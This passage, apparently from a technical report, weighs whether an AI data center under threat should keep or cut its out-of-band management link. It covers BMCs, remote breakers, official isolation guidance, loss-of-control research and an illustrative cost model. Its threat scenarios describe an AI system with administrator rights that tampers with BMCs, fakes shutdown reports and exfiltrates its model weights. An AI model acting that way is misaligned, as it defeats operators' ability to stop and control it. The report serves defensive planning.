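A remotely operated breaker has a motor or coil that opens it in response to an electrical signal. It can stop a host whose BMC has failed or does not carry out commands, but it is imprecise. In the earlier example, 50 pairs of breakers supplied 12,500 servers, so opening both breakers in a pair would stop at least 250 servers, along with any storage or switches on the same circuits.

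The operator also needs to check that the breaker is independent of the management network. A remotely switched power strip on the same management switch as the BMCs, as in Dell's guide, isn't, and neither is Oxide's power controller. A separate control line and login would fix this, but the operator would have to guard the new line, because anyone who took it over could shut down the site.

### What has to be ready beforehand

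Staff can't add hardware quickly in an emergency, so reserved ports, chips that check firmware, one-way links, remotely operated breakers and spare control modules must be in place before the operator cuts the production links. The gateway's command filter and approval system must also be in place by then, and staff must have tried them. InfoQ (2026) recommends making someone clearly responsible for BMC security, because otherwise neither the infrastructure team nor the security team tends to take responsibility for it.

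Staff can quickly unplug a link, cancel accounts they don't need and end open sessions. If the gateway supports it, they can also require a second approver or allow only shutdown commands. These measures don't rely on the servers' BMCs, so they work even if some BMCs are already compromised.

The operator can change BMC settings during an emergency, but this is less reliable. At the speed assumed earlier for power-off commands, a script can turn off 12,500 host interfaces in about 21 minutes. Some BMCs will fail to respond, and a compromised one may report the change without making it. Firmware updates are riskier because a failed update could disable the BMC.

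Staff should block traffic between BMCs at the management switches before changing the BMCs. The site has fewer switches (261) than BMCs, and the untrusted hosts don't normally control the switches. A mistake in a switch's rules could also lock out the operators, so someone should be standing by with a serial cable before the first change.

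## When should the management link be kept, and when should it be cut too?

An operator should normally keep the management link during an accidental network fault, and cut it when an intruder or an AI system might use it. An operator who cuts it is relying on people in the building to stop the servers. If they can't, or would need days, the servers keep running with nobody in control of them, and keeping a restricted link may be less risky.

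### The case for each policy

The argument for keeping the management link is that a site's computers keep running after its network is cut. Ransomware can go on encrypting disks, and an AI system with administrator rights can delete logs or attack other servers in the building. Without the link, staff elsewhere can't see or stop this. During the 2021 outage, Facebook's engineers couldn't confirm the cause until they got inside the data centers. Managers who can't see what is happening may also restore the production links too early, which would be worse than keeping a narrow management link from the start.

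Xona Partners and the security agencies that advised telecoms companies come closest to this view, because they want a management path that works when the production network fails. But they wrote for phone companies, whose equipment doesn't normally act against its owner.

The argument for cutting the management link too is that a single remaining path can undo the isolation. Even the slowest console line can carry a 300-byte instruction, and an intruder with one stolen login may be able to do everything an operator can. Restrictions on the link reduce this danger, but most are software settings that staff have to trust, whereas anyone can see that a cable is unplugged. Cutting the link also protects the operator's other sites, because it connects to the laptops and login servers that control them.

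The operator can also cut the management link along with everything else, then reconnect a restricted version after checks. There is good reason to do this at the start of an incident, when staff know least about it, because a harmless link can be reconnected with the loss of some hours, but a model that has already left the data center can't be recalled. However, a remote shutdown may be most useful in those same hours, and somebody has to be at the site to reconnect the cable.

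In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) suggests that AI data centers restart in a "safe mode" after an incident, for diagnostics, until staff have verified that the threat is gone. Operators could restore a management link in similar stages, starting with outgoing readings or power commands and adding full consoles later.

### Official advice on isolating vital systems

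The most detailed official advice is *CI Fortify* (July 2026), a guide from the Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's cybersecurity agency. Partners on the guide include CISA, the FBI, and the British and New Zealand cybersecurity centres, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on isolating vital systems*. The guide covers the computers that run equipment such as power grids and water plants, and does not mention AI data centers. The Australian Signals Directorate's announcement of the guide, *New advice to help organisations isolate their vital OT and enabling systems*, mentions advanced AI only as something that makes attackers more capable.

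The agencies recommend cutting access in stages as the threat grows, and use a fictitious electricity company as an example. The company first stops remote workers from reaching its control systems, then stops remote access from its own premises. Next it cuts the links between its other networks and the control systems, then the less important links to other companies' control systems, and finally all remaining links. The agencies insist that any staged plan must still aim for total isolation.

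Remote operators therefore lose access first in this plan, whereas isolation with a management link keeps them connected after all other connections are cut. The agencies' sequence suits a power company with a staffed control room inside the boundary. At an AI data center whose operators all work in another city, the first step would cut off everyone who normally runs the servers.

The agencies accept management links but want operators to connect management ports to dedicated out-of-band equipment. They recognize that a network spread over many places may need a carrier's lines to reach that equipment. Operators must then protect those lines with strong encryption used only for management traffic, and block remote access from less trusted networks. An AI company following this advice could probably keep a link from an isolated site to a guarded operations room with dedicated computers, but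 not to an engineer's ordinary laptop at home.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2025) sets a target of keeping critical services running through three months of isolation. A site will probably need outside help in that time. If the chance of a fault that on-site staff can't fix is 1% a day, the chance of at least one such fault is about 5% over five days and about 60% over three months.

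Long isolation also creates new risks. The 2026 guide warns that isolated systems miss security updates and are harder to monitor from outside. Staff have to carry files in on removable drives, which may be infected, and the machines that scan those drives may be out of date too. Over several months, the drives could become a worse route for malware than a closely monitored link.

The agencies also want operators to keep checking that the isolation holds. Staff should inspect routing tables and send test traffic from both sides to see whether any gets through. Without a management link, someone in the building has to run the tests from the inside.

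### Plans for losing control of an AI system

Researchers have begun to plan for AI systems that operate outside anyone's control, but some of this work concerns emergencies that extend far beyond one data center. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND paper, examines nuclear electromagnetic pulses, a worldwide internet shutdown, and AI tools that would hunt a rogue system. Vermeer deliberately leaves out local measures such as dividing networks or cutting power to data centers, though he thinks they are likely to be critical parts of an overall strategy.

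His analysis of an internet shutdown is still useful here. He points out that a shutdown would contain an AI system but not remove it, and that people would have to coordinate the removal without the internet. Staff at an isolated site would face a smaller version of this problem, because they would still have to stop or clean the servers after cutting the links.

Gruetzemacher separates accidental loss of control, in which AI systems interact too fast for people to intervene, from adversarial loss of control, in which a system works against its operators. For accidents, he recommends automatic circuit breakers that people can quickly reset, like the rules that halt trading when share prices fall sharply. For adversarial cases, he wants each restriction to stay in place until someone has verified that the threat is gone, because a contained system may still be running and lifting the restrictions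 too soon would bring back the original threat.

He also argues that a circuit breaker should disconnect by default if someone compromises it. A management gateway built on this principle would drop the link whenever its command filter failed. This is the right choice against an adversary, but it could lock operators out during an ordinary software fault.

In his scheme, isolating a single data center is in the mildest of three classes of response, along with closer monitoring of the AI system. At a site run from another city, these two measures conflict, because cutting the management link also ends the monitoring. A one-way link that carries only readings would preserve some of the monitoring.

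The RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. Its summary recommends that AI developers prepare "rapid and flexible" containment measures and regularly rehearse their escalation procedures, but it doesn't specify what should happen to management links.

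### Four situations

The table applies the three policies to four situations. Its starting points are judgments based on how the links work and on the incidents described earlier. No official body has issued them for AI sites.

| Situation | Starting point | Fact that changes the answer |
|---|---|---|
| A spreading network fault | Keep the link | The fault is spreading through the management network |
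| An outside intruder | Keep a restricted link | The intruder may have entered from the operator's side |
| Ransomware that may hold management credentials | Cut the link, then reconnect it with new credentials | The management logins are separate and show no sign of theft |
| An AI system that may have administrator rights on hosts | Cut the link and work from inside the building | Nobody on site can stop the servers in time |

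Keeping the management link during a network fault carries little risk, because nobody is trying to misuse it. CenturyLink was the exception, because its management channel was spreading malformed packets and engineers had to close it. If BMCs or management switches slow down along with the production network, staff should suspect that the management link is spreading the fault.

When the intruder is an outsider, whether to keep the management link depends on where they got in. Someone who broke into the production servers and has never had a management login gains little from the link, while the operator can use it to watch the servers and switch them off. Viasat's attacker got in through the management side, so cutting that access would have interrupted the attack. If staff can't tell where the intruder got in, they should assume the intruder can use the link.

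Ransomware requires a faster decision. Under the ransomware checklist in CISA's joint guide with the FBI and NSA, victims should isolate affected systems immediately and, if several seem affected, take the network offline at the switches. To do this, staff need control of the switches, either over a management network or by hand. Taking the network offline this way also disconnects any BMCs that use those switches.

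Ransomware already running on a server can continue encrypting files without an outside link, but attackers with stolen management passwords could use the management link to reach machines that the ransomware has missed. The operator should therefore cut the link, have on-site staff stop the affected servers, and issue new credentials from a clean computer before reconnecting. If the management accounts have always been separate from the office accounts and use hardware keys, the operator may be able to keep a restricted link throughout.

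An AI system with administrator rights might be able to use the link, and might also have altered the BMCs that carry out the operator's commands. The link would then be just as dangerous but give the operator less control than it seems to. The best response is to cut it and have staff open the breakers for any servers that ignore the BMCs. At an unstaffed site, a link that carries only power commands is probably better than nothing while people travel there. The case for cutting is stronger if copies of the system at other sites could exchange short messages with it over the link.

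The operator may not know at first which of these situations it faces. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise, participants acting as a committee of the US National Security Council had to respond to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and working out who was responsible emerged as a key need. An isolated site has a similar problem, because an AI system, a human intruder and a serious fault may all look alike in the first hour. At a well-staffed site, that uncertainty favours cutting the management link first.

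### Comparing the two risks

An operator can compare the policies by estimating the average loss from each. The simplest rule is to keep the link when

chance of misuse × loss from misuse < chance of need × loss from lacking it.

The left side should include only misuse that cutting the link would prevent, and the right side only losses that people in the building couldn't prevent themselves. The right side therefore falls as on-site shutdown gets faster.

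Suppose the operator of the site with 12,500 servers suspects an AI system of acting outside its authority. There is a 1% chance that someone steals a model through a full management link, causing a $500 million loss. There is a 20% chance that the servers need an emergency shutdown as soon as isolation begins, and each hour of delay then costs $1 million in destroyed data and damaged equipment. These figures are invented for illustration.

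Keeping the link has an expected cost of

0.01 × $500 million = $5 million.

Cutting it costs

0.2 × $1 million = $0.2 million

for each extra hour that on-site staff need compared with remote operators, who could switch the servers off in about 21 minutes. The two policies cost the same when the extra delay is 5 ÷ 0.2 = 25 hours.

For the third policy, suppose staff cut the link, spend two hours on checks, and reconnect it for power commands only. If the restriction lowers the chance of misuse to 0.1%, the expected loss from misuse is $0.5 million. The two-hour delay adds up to $0.4 million. The table uses the shutdown times estimated earlier.

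| How on-site staff stop the servers | Time needed | Keep the full link | Cut it for good | Cut, check, reconnect for power commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four people pressing power buttons | 52 hours | $5 million | $10.3 million | $0.9 million |
| Four people using rack switches | 13 hours | $5 million | $2.5 million | $0.9 million |
| Twenty people using rack switches | 2.6 hours | $5 million | $0.45 million | $0.9 million |
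| A script on the local management network | 21 minutes | $5 million | Almost nothing | $0.5 million |

If the only choice is between keeping the management link and cutting it, the site with four people pressing buttons should keep it, and the other three sites should cut it. If reconnecting a restricted link is also possible, that is the best option for both four-person crews. The sites with twenty people or a working local script should still leave the link unplugged.

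The result depends heavily on the invented inputs. If losing the model would cost $50 billion instead of $500 million, the break-even delay rises from 25 hours to 2,500, or more than three months. An operator who believes a loss could be that large should cut the link in almost any situation and spend money on a way to stop the servers from inside the data center.

The link is also worth less if the BMCs may not respond. If there is a 50% chance that they will carry out remote commands, the expected benefit of the link halves and the break-even delay doubles to 50 hours. The BMCs may not respond to the local script either.

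A more hostile AI system makes both an emergency shutdown and misuse of the management link more likely. If both chances double, both sides of the rule double too, and the choice between keeping and cutting the link stays the same. New information favors cutting the link only if it raises the chance of misuse by a larger factor than the chance of a shutdown. Evidence that the AI system has reached the management gateway would do this, but evidence that it is deleting files on its own server might not.

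### Setting the conditions in advance

Staff shouldn't have to do these calculations during an emergency. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise operators to define in advance what will trigger each stage of isolation, and to keep a printed copy of the plan in a secure place. For an AI site, triggers for cutting the management link could include an unexplained login at the gateway, or a BMC that reports a server as off while the server's power meter shows it running.

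The plan also needs conditions for reconnecting. Staff might have to replace the management credentials, check the gateway from a clean computer, and confirm with test traffic that no other path leaves the site. One person on shift should be able to cut the link, but reconnecting it can require two people, with at least one in the building.

Whether to connect the management link may depend on the shift. If twenty people can stop the servers during the day but only four guards and technicians are there at night, operators could reasonably respond to the same warning by leaving the link unplugged at noon but reconnecting it for power commands at midnight.
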